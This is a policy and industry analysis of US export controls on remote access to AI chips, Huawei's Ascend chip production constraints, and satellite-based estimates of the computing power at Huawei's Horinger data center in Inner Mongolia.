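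Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which matter most to operators that want to buy more chips.

A separate provision requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence even if it has no Chinese customers. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed. The exemption applies only to this provision, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need a licence to rent ByteDance 1,000 H100s. An earlier draft reportedly listed Norway and South Africa too. Leaving Norway out makes it easier for Nscale to import chips there, but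 it still needs a licence to keep serving ByteDance above the threshold.

### The first effects

Suppliers and lenders reacted within days. Bankers stopped work on the $480 million loan for the Malaysian data center, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. Nanos and colleagues write that Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they can't ship servers already on order, and that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on November 23 to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed firms.

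These reactions affect future capacity more than present use. A data center that already has its chips can keep serving ByteDance during the 90 days, while one still waiting for servers can't open. The effect on models should therefore appear gradually in 2027, unless BIS refuses most licences and existing services shut down in February.

China's large technology companies expect delays. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that a future generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop, and said of the rule, "It sets everyone back in China." Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centers. These warnings are fairly good evidence, because executives have little reason to exaggerate such problems to their own shareholders.

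An analyst at Maybank expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they invested early in data centers inside China. He considers Moonshot AI and MiniMax the most vulnerable because they would have to rent from their rivals. ByteDance's position depends on how much of Seed's compute is abroad. If the share is a third, as it is for Chinese firms overall, losing all of it would leave Seed with about 233,000 of the projected 350,000 B300e. If it is half, Seed would have 175,000 left, just below the bottom of the projected range.

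### Ways around the rule

The largest remaining gap in the rule may be inside the United States. According to Nanos and colleagues, Chinese companies can still legally build data centers there and use them from abroad, because chips that stay in the country are never exported. Doing so would put their computers within easy reach of American courts and regulators, which may deter the companies the rule is meant to restrict. The US government could also close this gap later.

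The exemption for commercial recommender systems matters particularly to ByteDance because TikTok depends on such a system to choose the videos each user sees. A data center may supply ByteDance with any number of chips for recommendations without a licence, but the same chips can also train a language model. The operator would have to find out how ByteDance is using them, and customers don't normally let operators inspect their programs.

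ByteDance could also rent 700 H100s at each of many unconnected sites and use them to answer users' requests, which doesn't require the sites to work together. But replacing 1 million H100e this way would take more than 1,300 sites, so small rentals could make up for only a small part of the loss.

Hidden ownership is a more serious problem. A data center operator has to check whether a Chinese company directly or indirectly controls its customer, which can be difficult when the customer is owned through a chain of subsidiaries in several countries. Shortly before the rule came out, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, called for stricter checks on the identity and ownership of cloud customers. The licence requirement also depends on what the supplier knows, so a customer that deceives everyone may go undetected until an investigation.

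### Legal objections and China's response

Lawyers have questioned how the rule treats data centers that were already serving Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of those earlier arrangements "contestable". For years, BIS had told companies that supplying cloud capacity was outside its rules, and operators bought chips and signed leases on that basis. An operator could argue that nothing is exported or transferred when a computer it already owns gets a new user.

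It could also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. The bill would let the government restrict access to advanced technology through the cloud, and it would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that power.

BIS describes the rule as an extension of its existing controls, which already cover shipments to companies with Chinese parents. This argument is strong for new shipments, because the government has long restricted exports based on how the buyer will use them, but weaker for chips that were delivered legally years ago. Even so, an operator that needs licences for its next chips has good reason not to sue BIS, which grants those licences. Companies can submit comments until January 19, 2027, and will probably address the threshold and the definition of linked data centers.

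China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law to control business in other countries (蔺, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). It also accused the United States of departing from an understanding between the two countries' leaders. Rhodium Group thinks fear of Chinese retaliation is one reason the Trump administration may not fully enforce the rule.

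### Cutting off access or selling it

By IFP's figures for the end of 2027, losing all rented capacity would reduce Chinese firms' compute from 8.8 million to 6 million H100e. This would widen an American lead of 6:1 to about 9:1, even if none of the freed chips went to American users. Rhodium Group estimates that the ratio in 2027 would rise from 6:1 to 12:1 if the United States also stopped smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences.

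Rhodium Group considers the alternative of letting Chinese companies rent from American hyperscalers under official supervision. Like Huang, supporters of this approach hope to gain influence over China by keeping it dependent. Rented chips suit that purpose better than exported ones because the owner can end a rental, while an H200 in Beijing will keep working whatever the United States decides. But the November rule showed Chinese companies that the US government can cut off their access at short notice, so they have more reason to treat rented capacity as temporary.

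| Rhodium Group's scenario for 2030 | China expands chip production successfully | China's chip production stays weak |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised renting from American companies | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement of all controls | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |

In these scenarios, strict enforcement more than triples the American lead if Chinese chip production stays weak, but increases it by only about two-thirds if production expands. How much the loss of foreign data centers hurts ByteDance in the long run therefore depends largely on how many chips Huawei and other Chinese companies can make.

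## Huawei's Ascend chips: what limits production in China

Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, designs the Ascend, the best-selling Chinese AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It estimates that Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, or 26 times as much computing power. Even at the favourable end of the estimate's range, Huawei would produce only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia.

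Nvidia makes about 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is about 6.6 times as fast (3.9 H100e against 0.59). Multiplying the two gives the 26-fold gap in total computing power. A memory shortage limits how many Ascend chips Huawei can make, and the limits of Chinese factories restrict how fast each chip can be.

The figure of 1.5 million matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 chips for 2025 is also close to the 812,000 Huawei cards that the research firm IDC counted in China that year, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department had said China would make only 200,000 AI chips that year, and as late as December McGuire treated 800,000 as an aggressive assumption. Huawei beat those expectations, but it used foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C,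 its main chip in 2025, showed processor silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, both Korean companies.

Epoch AI's breakdown for 2026 shows how much still depends on such parts. The last column gives the number of chips multiplied by 0.76 H100e for the 910C and 0.5 H100e for the newer 950. Its total is slightly less than 880,000 because of rounding.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory | H100e |
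|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

### Manufacturing without the best machines

Huawei designs its chips but relies on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to manufacture them. Chip factories use light to project circuit patterns onto silicon discs called wafers, a step known as lithography. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. TSMC's most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print with this light, and export controls keep them out of China.

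SMIC has to use deep ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. To print lines closer together than this light can print in one pass, it splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them one after another. The extra passes make every wafer slower and more expensive to produce, and they add opportunities for error because each pass has to line up almost perfectly with the last.

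SMIC's best manufacturing process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the 224 million in TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20% more than its current one, and Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

Huawei could make up for lower density with larger chips, but they are more likely to contain a defect. A wafer is cut into rectangular pieces called dies, and one badly placed flaw can ruin a die. If flaws fall at random, the proportion of working dies, called the yield, is:

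Yield = e^(−D × A)

Here *D* is the number of flaws per square centimetre and *A* is the die's area, so their product is the average number of flaws per die. The formula gives the chance that a die has none. Epoch AI uses the example of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip, which has an area of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these dies work, *D* is about 0.26, which gives the following yields for larger dies. The last column ignores partial dies at the wafer's edge.

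| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 137 | 70% | 360 |
| Ascend 950, each of two dies | 400 | 35% | 62 |
| Ascend 910C, each of two dies | 665 | 18% | 19 |
| Near the largest printable size | 800 | 12% | 11 |

The 70% figure is an assumption, and chipmakers can still use some flawed dies by switching off the damaged part. But the low yields are plausible. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of SMIC's dies worked at the 7-nanometre node, compared with 90% of TSMC's.

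Yield probably explains why the Ascend 950 is slower than the chip it replaces. Huawei cut the size of each die by 40%, which in this example triples the number of working dies per wafer. McGuire suspects that SMIC made few or none of the earlier chips. By his account, TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024 despite the export controls. That would have been just about enough for all the 910Bs and 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimates from late 2024 to 2026, which needed roughly three million dies if a fifth were lost in packaging. If he is right, the 950 is the first Ascend in years to test SMIC's ability to produce in large volumes.

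SMIC's yields don't seem to limit Ascend production in 2026. At 31 chips per wafer, the year's 1.07 million Ascend 950s would take about 3,000 wafers a month. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expected to devote ten times as many wafers to HBM by the end of the year.

### A faster roadmap

Huawei plans to release a new Ascend chip every year. The speeds and memory bandwidths below come mostly from the plan its rotating chairman presented in a speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025).

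| Chip | Release | H100e per chip | Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | 1 | 8 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 2 | 14.4 |

Most of the fourfold increase from the 950 to the 970 has to come from larger dies or from more dies in each package, because SMIC's gain in density is only 20%. Every extra part can fail during assembly, and a failed package wastes all the good silicon and memory inside it.

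In September 2026 Huawei brought the training version of the Ascend 960 forward by three quarters, to early 2027 (杨, 2026, *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*). Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculate that the new plan raises performance sevenfold over two generations. Part of that increase comes from designing the chips for less precise numbers. The gain in 8-bit speed appears to be no larger than in the 2025 plan. Huawei's new 4,096-chip system reaches 8 exaflops in that format (杨, 2026, *2026华为全联接大会*), or about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, which matches the earlier plan.

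The Ascend 960's earlier release date still matters because it could narrow Nvidia's lead. Epoch AI and McGuire both expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, which is roughly the ratio between Nvidia's Rubin and the Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic. If the 960 arrives in early 2027 with at least its original 4-bit speed, the ratio will be about 9 to 1 until Nvidia releases a faster chip. Somala and Bye, who wrote after the announcement, still put Huawei about four years behind. The 970, due in 2028, would be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200 from 2024.

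### The memory bottleneck

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies joined by vertical wires, with thousands of tiny wires connecting the stack to the processor beside it. Memory on a normal circuit board is too far from the processor for that many connections, so it delivers data much more slowly. HBM is hard to make because manufacturers have to thin, align and bond the dies, and one bad layer can ruin the stack.

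American controls on HBM sales to China took effect around the end of 2024. In the months before, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 166 million gigabytes. Chips made through the end of 2025 used about 122 million gigabytes, including packaging losses, and the remaining 45 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at 128 gigabytes each. Memory smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000. Together these make up the 430,000 in the 2026 estimate, and producing them would use up the stockpile.

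The smuggling estimate in this calculation is weak. Epoch AI inferred it from unusually high sales at two distributors of Samsung memory, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

Huawei has adapted its chips to the HBM shortage. A chip answers a user's request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and memory bandwidth matters more. The 950PR is intended for prefill and has only half the 910C's memory bandwidth, which leaves HBM for the 950DT. Xu described the 950PR's memory as a low-cost form of HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the memory used in phones, because a purported photograph shows it too far from the processor to be HBM.

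From 2027, Huawei will depend mainly on CXMT for HBM. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. These are year-end rates, and it takes about five months to turn a wafer into finished chips, so most of each year's growth shows up in the following year's output. Epoch AI assumes Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% by 2028, because Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers need it too. A smaller manufacturer, XMC, adds about a tenth as much as CXMT.

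On these assumptions, Chinese HBM alone supports about 120,000 H100e of Huawei chips in 2026, half a percent of Nvidia's output. By 2028 it supports about 1 million H100e, but by then Nvidia produces nearly 100 million. Huawei's share is still only about 1%. Epoch AI divides the gap into the amount of usable memory and the computing power that each company gets from a gigabyte of it:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
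|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

China closes most of the gap in memory supply, but Nvidia gets more and more computing power from each gigabyte of memory. Huawei's roadmap does not show the same improvement. The Ascend 960 is twice as fast as the 950DT but also has twice as much memory, so the same supply of HBM is enough for half as many chips, with the same total computing power. Huawei could put less memory in each chip, but it would then need more silicon from SMIC.

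The 1% estimate leaves out smuggled HBM and chips like the 950PR, so it covers only part of Huawei's output. McGuire estimated the number of chips without modelling memory and still reached a similar result of 1–2% of Nvidia's output in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

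The most recent evidence raises doubts about the start of this expansion. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in large volumes in late November 2026. Huawei has not said where its own HBM comes from. If Chinese HBM came too late to make any of the 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei's output for the year would be about 14% lower.

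State media are more optimistic. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Global Times, presents CXMT's new generation of memory as part of a broad advance across the Chinese chip industry. The first products are LPDDR chips, which could help Huawei make more processors like the 950PR but cannot replace HBM in training or decode.

### Software that wastes less of the chip

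Software determines how much of a chip's rated speed users get. It divides the work among the chips and schedules when each one calculates, reads memory or sends data. On Nvidia's GB300, SemiAnalysis measured 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one model-serving program and 9,228 with another, although each user received answers at the same speed in both tests.

Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA is CANN, which came out more than ten years later. Blablová and Rahman found that developers often described CANN as unstable and poorly documented, with frequent crashes. Huawei has sent engineers to help large customers convert their programs, but DeepSeek's attempt to train a model on Ascend chips still failed.

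In DeepSeek's own tests, a 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, compared with 76% based on their specifications, a shortfall of about a fifth. If every Ascend chip fell short by as much, Nvidia's lead in 2026 would grow from 26-fold to about 33-fold. This estimate is rough because the shortfall varies by task and the 950 has a different design.

Huawei is trying to make its chips easier to use. CUDA programmers write code as many small threads that can each follow their own path, while older Ascend chips required programmers to arrange data in regular blocks. The 950 supports both methods. Huawei also announced in early 2026 that CANN worked with PyTorch, the most common tool for building models, and that it had published all of CANN's source code, which lets outside developers find and fix faults.

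Export controls could speed up improvements to Huawei's software. Nvidia improved CUDA partly by watching leading developers push its chips to their limits. Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to push Huawei's chips in the same way, and many of them publish their methods. Software is probably the easiest of Huawei's problems to solve, since it needs no foreign machines, but it can only bring the chips closer to their rated performance.

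### Thousands of chips in one machine

Huawei compensates for slow chips mainly by connecting more of them. It calls a group of connected chips a SuperPoD, and the links are so fast that programs can treat the group as one computer. The CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 cabinets, while Nvidia's usual system connects 72 chips in one cabinet. The table takes its chip specifications from Blablová and Rahman and its link figures from Epoch AI.

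| | 384 Ascend 910Cs | 72 Nvidia B300s |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (10¹⁵ operations a second) | 289 | 180 |
| Power for the chips alone (kilowatts) | 269 | 86 |
| Link speed per chip (gigabytes a second, each way) | 400 | 900 |

The Huawei system is 1.6 times as fast but uses five times as many chips, which need about three times as much power. The extra power use matters less where electricity is plentiful, as at Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia.

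The links also need power. Copper cables are fast and reliable, but Xu said they could connect two cabinets at most, so larger systems need optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Huawei's next system, with 4,096 Ascend 960s, would have needed 48,000 of these modules. Wallstreetcn reports that Huawei replaced them with 5,500 larger optical units and saved more than 550 kilowatts. That is about 134 watts per chip, nearly a fifth of what a 910C uses for computing.

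Huawei's largest planned system for 2026, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets. Huawei can let 384 chips all communicate with each other at full speed at the same time, but it can't do this with 8,192. Instead, it connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups in the full system. Data for a distant chip has to pass through several shared links, any of which may be congested. Each chip can send about one terabyte a second, but the data may arrive more slowly. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much slower the long routes are.

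Mixture-of-experts models suit this arrangement well. They send each token through only a few of many specialised parts, called experts. When the experts are spread over more chips, each chip stores and reads fewer of them. The chips then exchange many very small messages, so the delay in sending each message matters more than the capacity of the link. Programmers still have to keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips.

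Huawei has so far delivered smaller systems than it announced. The Atlas 950 it displayed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, and Huawei has cut the Atlas 960 from a planned 15,488 chips to 4,096. It has made more progress with its older SuperPoDs, which use 910C chips. Huawei had installed more than 1,000 of them by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), up from about 300 a year earlier. At 384 chips each, they would provide about 290,000 H100 equivalents.

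### Judging systems instead of chips

Xu acknowledges that China will lag in manufacturing for a relatively long time. He argues that customers buy complete systems, so Huawei can compete using weaker chips if it connects them well. Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods* also reports this argument. Huawei has decades of experience in communications networks, and Epoch AI agrees that networking is where it is most competitive with Nvidia.

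By Huawei's own comparison, its system would be more powerful than Nvidia's but would need far more chips. Xu said that the full Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's next system, the NVL144. The 144 in that name refers to dies, with two per chip, so Nvidia's system has 72 chips. Huawei's has 114 times as many. By Huawei's figures, each of its chips therefore has about one-seventeenth of the computing power of one of Nvidia's (6.7 ÷ 114).

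Huawei also reports that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in ordinary clusters of 100,000 chips, and that large SuperPoDs increased the share of the chips' rated speed in use 2.75-fold in a simulation. Removing a 40% delay would make training only 1.67 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6). For a 2.75-fold gain, ordinary clusters would have to lose at least 64% of training time to communication, or the SuperPoDs would have to save time in other ways. Huawei compared its system with eight-chip servers, not with Nvidia's 72-chip systems.

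Even if the 2.75 figure were right for every Ascend chip and Nvidia gained nothing from its own links, Nvidia's lead in 2026 would still be more than ninefold. A SuperPoD makes better use of chips but does not increase their number. Huawei may produce 320,000 950DTs in 2026, enough for 39 full-size SuperPoDs with a combined 160,000 H100e. Together, they could complete about one training run the size of Grok 4's in three months.

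Huawei's chips compare better on price. If a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and a B300 costs $40,000, Nvidia offers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A company that mainly generates text might then pay about as much for the same output with either chip, leaving aside electricity and software. Jensen Huang's remark in 2025 that China was "right behind us" is easier to defend for this kind of work than for training. As The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, the company also wants to compete abroad. But when it announced its new roadmap, Huawei admitted that it can't yet meet demand at home, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

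### An optimistic 2030 and the years after

Epoch AI also estimated what Huawei could produce if China's memory industry grew unusually fast. In this scenario, Chinese factories process 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030, compared with 1.4 million in some forecasts. They use 30% of these wafers for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. The scenario also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, which has 384 gigabytes of memory and is about four times as fast as an H100.

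Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or roughly 3 to 4.5 million chips. That is six to nine times all the computing power in China at the end of 2025, and more than half of what Nvidia is producing in 2026. But it is only 12–18% of the output that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028, and Nvidia will probably have grown further by 2030. With 1.4 million wafers a month instead of 2 million, Huawei's output would fall to between 8 and 13 million H100e.

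The scenario is a rough calculation. Huawei hasn't published the 980's speed or memory, so Epoch AI extended the trend from earlier chips. It also depends on SMIC supplying enough silicon and other companies packaging it without losing many chips. But forecasters badly underestimated Huawei in 2025, and Chinese memory makers could again grow faster than expected.

Those who expect China to catch up after 2030 base their forecast on a different way of making chips. Huawei plans to stack processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. By 2031 it hopes that two stacked layers made with a 5-nanometre process will hold as many transistors per square millimetre of chip area as a 1.4-nanometre process would allow. Stacking also shortens some of the wires inside the chip, so signals arrive sooner and use less power. Huawei reports that its first phone chip made this way, in 2026, had 54% more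 transistors per square millimetre.

An AI chip is much harder to stack than a phone chip. A phone chip uses about 10 watts, while an Ascend produces hundreds of watts of heat that has to escape through the layers. Larger dies also reduce yield. At the defect rate in the earlier example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, but only 1–2% of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Manufacturers can avoid much of this loss by testing the dies before joining them. Because AI chips are harder to stack, Huawei intends to practise on phones until 2030, when it plans to release the first folded Ascend. Nvidia is expected to stack its own, denser dies in 2028.

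China has some advantages in this work. Its companies have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and the memory maker YMTC already uses the necessary bonding method. Export controls do not cover most of the machines for joining two layers, but they do cover some of the equipment for making vertical connections through the silicon, which Huawei would need for three or more layers.

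## Huawei's Horinger data center and China's electricity advantage

Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centers in Horinger, a district south of Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate the site's computing power for Epoch AI at 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The region has plenty of electricity, so the site is a useful test of the claim that electricity will decide the AI race.

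### From cooling towers to chips

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a data center's cooling equipment limits how much power its computers can draw. Much of this equipment stands on roofs, where satellites can photograph it. Cottier and Bye identified the type, size and number of cooling units at Horinger, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and converted that figure into IT power, the electricity available to the computers.

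The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the North zone because it has far fewer cooling towers. AI servers need more cooling because they tend to draw more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average. Four finished buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power.

Three of the four buildings appear to be running. One satellite image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, some of the fans have coloured "ghosts", which suggest that the blades were turning, because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. Building 2 had shown no such signs by the time of the study.

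Cooling capacity indicates how much equipment a building could power, but some of its racks may be empty. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) therefore multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger district. This reduces the total from 286 megawatts to about 217, of which 170 are in the three running buildings.

| Building | Start of operation | IT power after the 76% adjustment (megawatts) | H100e |
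|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2025 | 42 | 19,000 |
| 4 | May 2026 | 45 | 22,000 |
| 5 | August 2026 | 83 | 40,000 |
| 2 | December 2026 (expected) | 46 | 23,000 |

Cottier and Bye then assumed that each building contained the chips Huawei was selling four months before the building opened. Under that assumption, Building 1 has a mix of Ascend 910Cs and older 910Bs, and the others have only 910Cs. The three running buildings would hold about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, which works out at about 1,500 watts per chip (170 megawatts ÷ 113,000). A 910C alone draws about 700 watts, and the servers' other processors, memory and network links account for the rest.

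At 0.76 H100e each, the 910Cs provide about 80,000 H100e (105,000 × 0.76). The 910Bs bring the total to roughly 81,000. If all of these chips worked together, they would take about six months to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

The number of chips is plausible, since it is only about a ninth of the 907,000 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026.

### The weakest step

The weakest part of the estimate is what the racks contain, which nobody outside Huawei knows. The 76% occupancy rate is an average for a whole district, including other owners' data centers. If Huawei's racks were all full, the total would be 107,000 H100e. The assumed chip types are based on national sales, not on evidence about these buildings.

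Building 5 adds to the uncertainty because it accounts for half of the estimated computing power. Epoch AI counts it as fully running from August 18, when an image showed its fans turning. But fans also turn when a building is only partly full, and Epoch AI allows three months after completion to install the servers in Building 2. If Building 5 was still nearly empty, Horinger had about 41,000 H100e, close to the bottom of the interval.

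The conversion from cooling to power is more reliable. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. An error of that size would put Horinger between 58,000 and 113,000 H100e, a much narrower range than the published interval.

Around June 2026, Epoch AI listed Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing, at 130,000 H100e. By mid-July, Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) put it at 32,000 and identified the chips as Nvidia H20s. The new chip identification probably explains most of the fourfold cut, because the H20 is much slower at arithmetic than the H100.

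### Horinger and the largest sites

When Cottier and Bye wrote, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million H100e, about 18 times Horinger's. Even at the top of its estimated range, Horinger would have a tenth of that, so the uncertainty about its racks hardly affects the comparison.

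The evidence for Colossus 2 is better because SpaceX described its chips in an investor filing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) cites 110,000 GB200s in the first cluster, 110,000 GB300s in the second and at least 220,000 more GB300s in the next expansion. These 440,000 chips, at 2.5 H100e each, come to 1.1 million H100e, which was the estimate in August.

The next four sites by computing power are also American. The smallest of them, Microsoft's in Atlanta, has 769,000 H100e, more than nine times as much as Horinger. In August 2024, the world's largest AI data center had about 80,000 H100e, a size Horinger reached two years later. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

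Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One is Huawei's campus at Wuhu, in eastern China. Tom's Hardware's *China is converting farmland into data centers* describes a "data island" on farmland there, intended to serve wealthy areas nearby. Inner Mongolia has cheaper power but is much further from those areas.

The other is a campus of the data center company VNET in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that it has 123,000 H100e, 50% more than Horinger, and speculates that ByteDance owns the chips. Ulanqab had attracted 84 data center projects worth more than 500 billion yuan ($74 billion) by the end of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). Alibaba gets 90% of the electricity for its data center there from green sources.

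The supply of chips may limit VNET's expansion more than the supply of buildings. Epoch AI projects that the campus will have 388,000 H100e on 700 megawatts by late 2027. That is the same computing power per megawatt as now, so Epoch AI seems to assume that the campus will add more 910Cs. It would need about 350,000 more, which is four-fifths of what Huawei can make in 2026 before its stock of foreign memory runs out. The same number of Ascend 950s would add only about two-thirds as much computing power.

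A larger Chinese site may already exist. The AI developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) has finished a one-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. The report relies on a single anonymous source at Bloomberg. At 1,500 watts per chip, a gigawatt would power about 670,000 chips, nearly three-quarters of all 910Cs sold by March 2026. The buildings and power connection may well be complete, but most of the racks are probably empty.

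### Computing power per megawatt

Horinger has 476 H100e per megawatt of IT power (81,000 ÷ 170), while Colossus 2 has 1,184 (1,475,000 ÷ 1,246). The American site can do about 2.5 times as much computing with the same electricity. The table also includes Zhangbei, Ulanqab and SpaceX's older Memphis site, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) describes.

| Site | Main chips | IT power (megawatts) | H100e | H100e per megawatt |
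|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200, B300 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 | 340 | 276,000 | 812 |
| VNET Ulanqab | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 | 123,000 | 557 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 189 |

These ratios mostly reflect the specifications of the chips Epoch AI believes each site has, since nobody has measured the sites' output. Ulanqab and Horinger use mainly the same chip, so the 17% difference between them probably comes from the estimates rather than the hardware. A comparison of complete systems gives a similar result. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* cites a SemiAnalysis calculation that Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system does 2.3 times as much work per watt as Huawei's 384-chip one.

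Zhangbei has the lowest ratio even though its chips come from Nvidia, because the slowed-down H20 still needs power for its memory and links.

Huawei's next chip may not improve Horinger's computing power per megawatt. Building 6, which Epoch AI expects to open in early 2028, can reportedly hold 100,000 Ascend 950s. If the building is 76% full and each chip equals 0.5 H100s, the chips would add 38,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) and need 135 megawatts, which is only about 280 H100e per megawatt. The 950 would do better in 4-bit arithmetic.

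Inefficient chips add little to running costs where power is cheap. One H100e at Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts, compared with 0.84 at Colossus 2. With 40% extra for cooling and other overhead, the difference over a year is about 15,500 kilowatt-hours, or $775 at an assumed 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is about 4% of the cost of renting an H100e for a year at $2 an hour.

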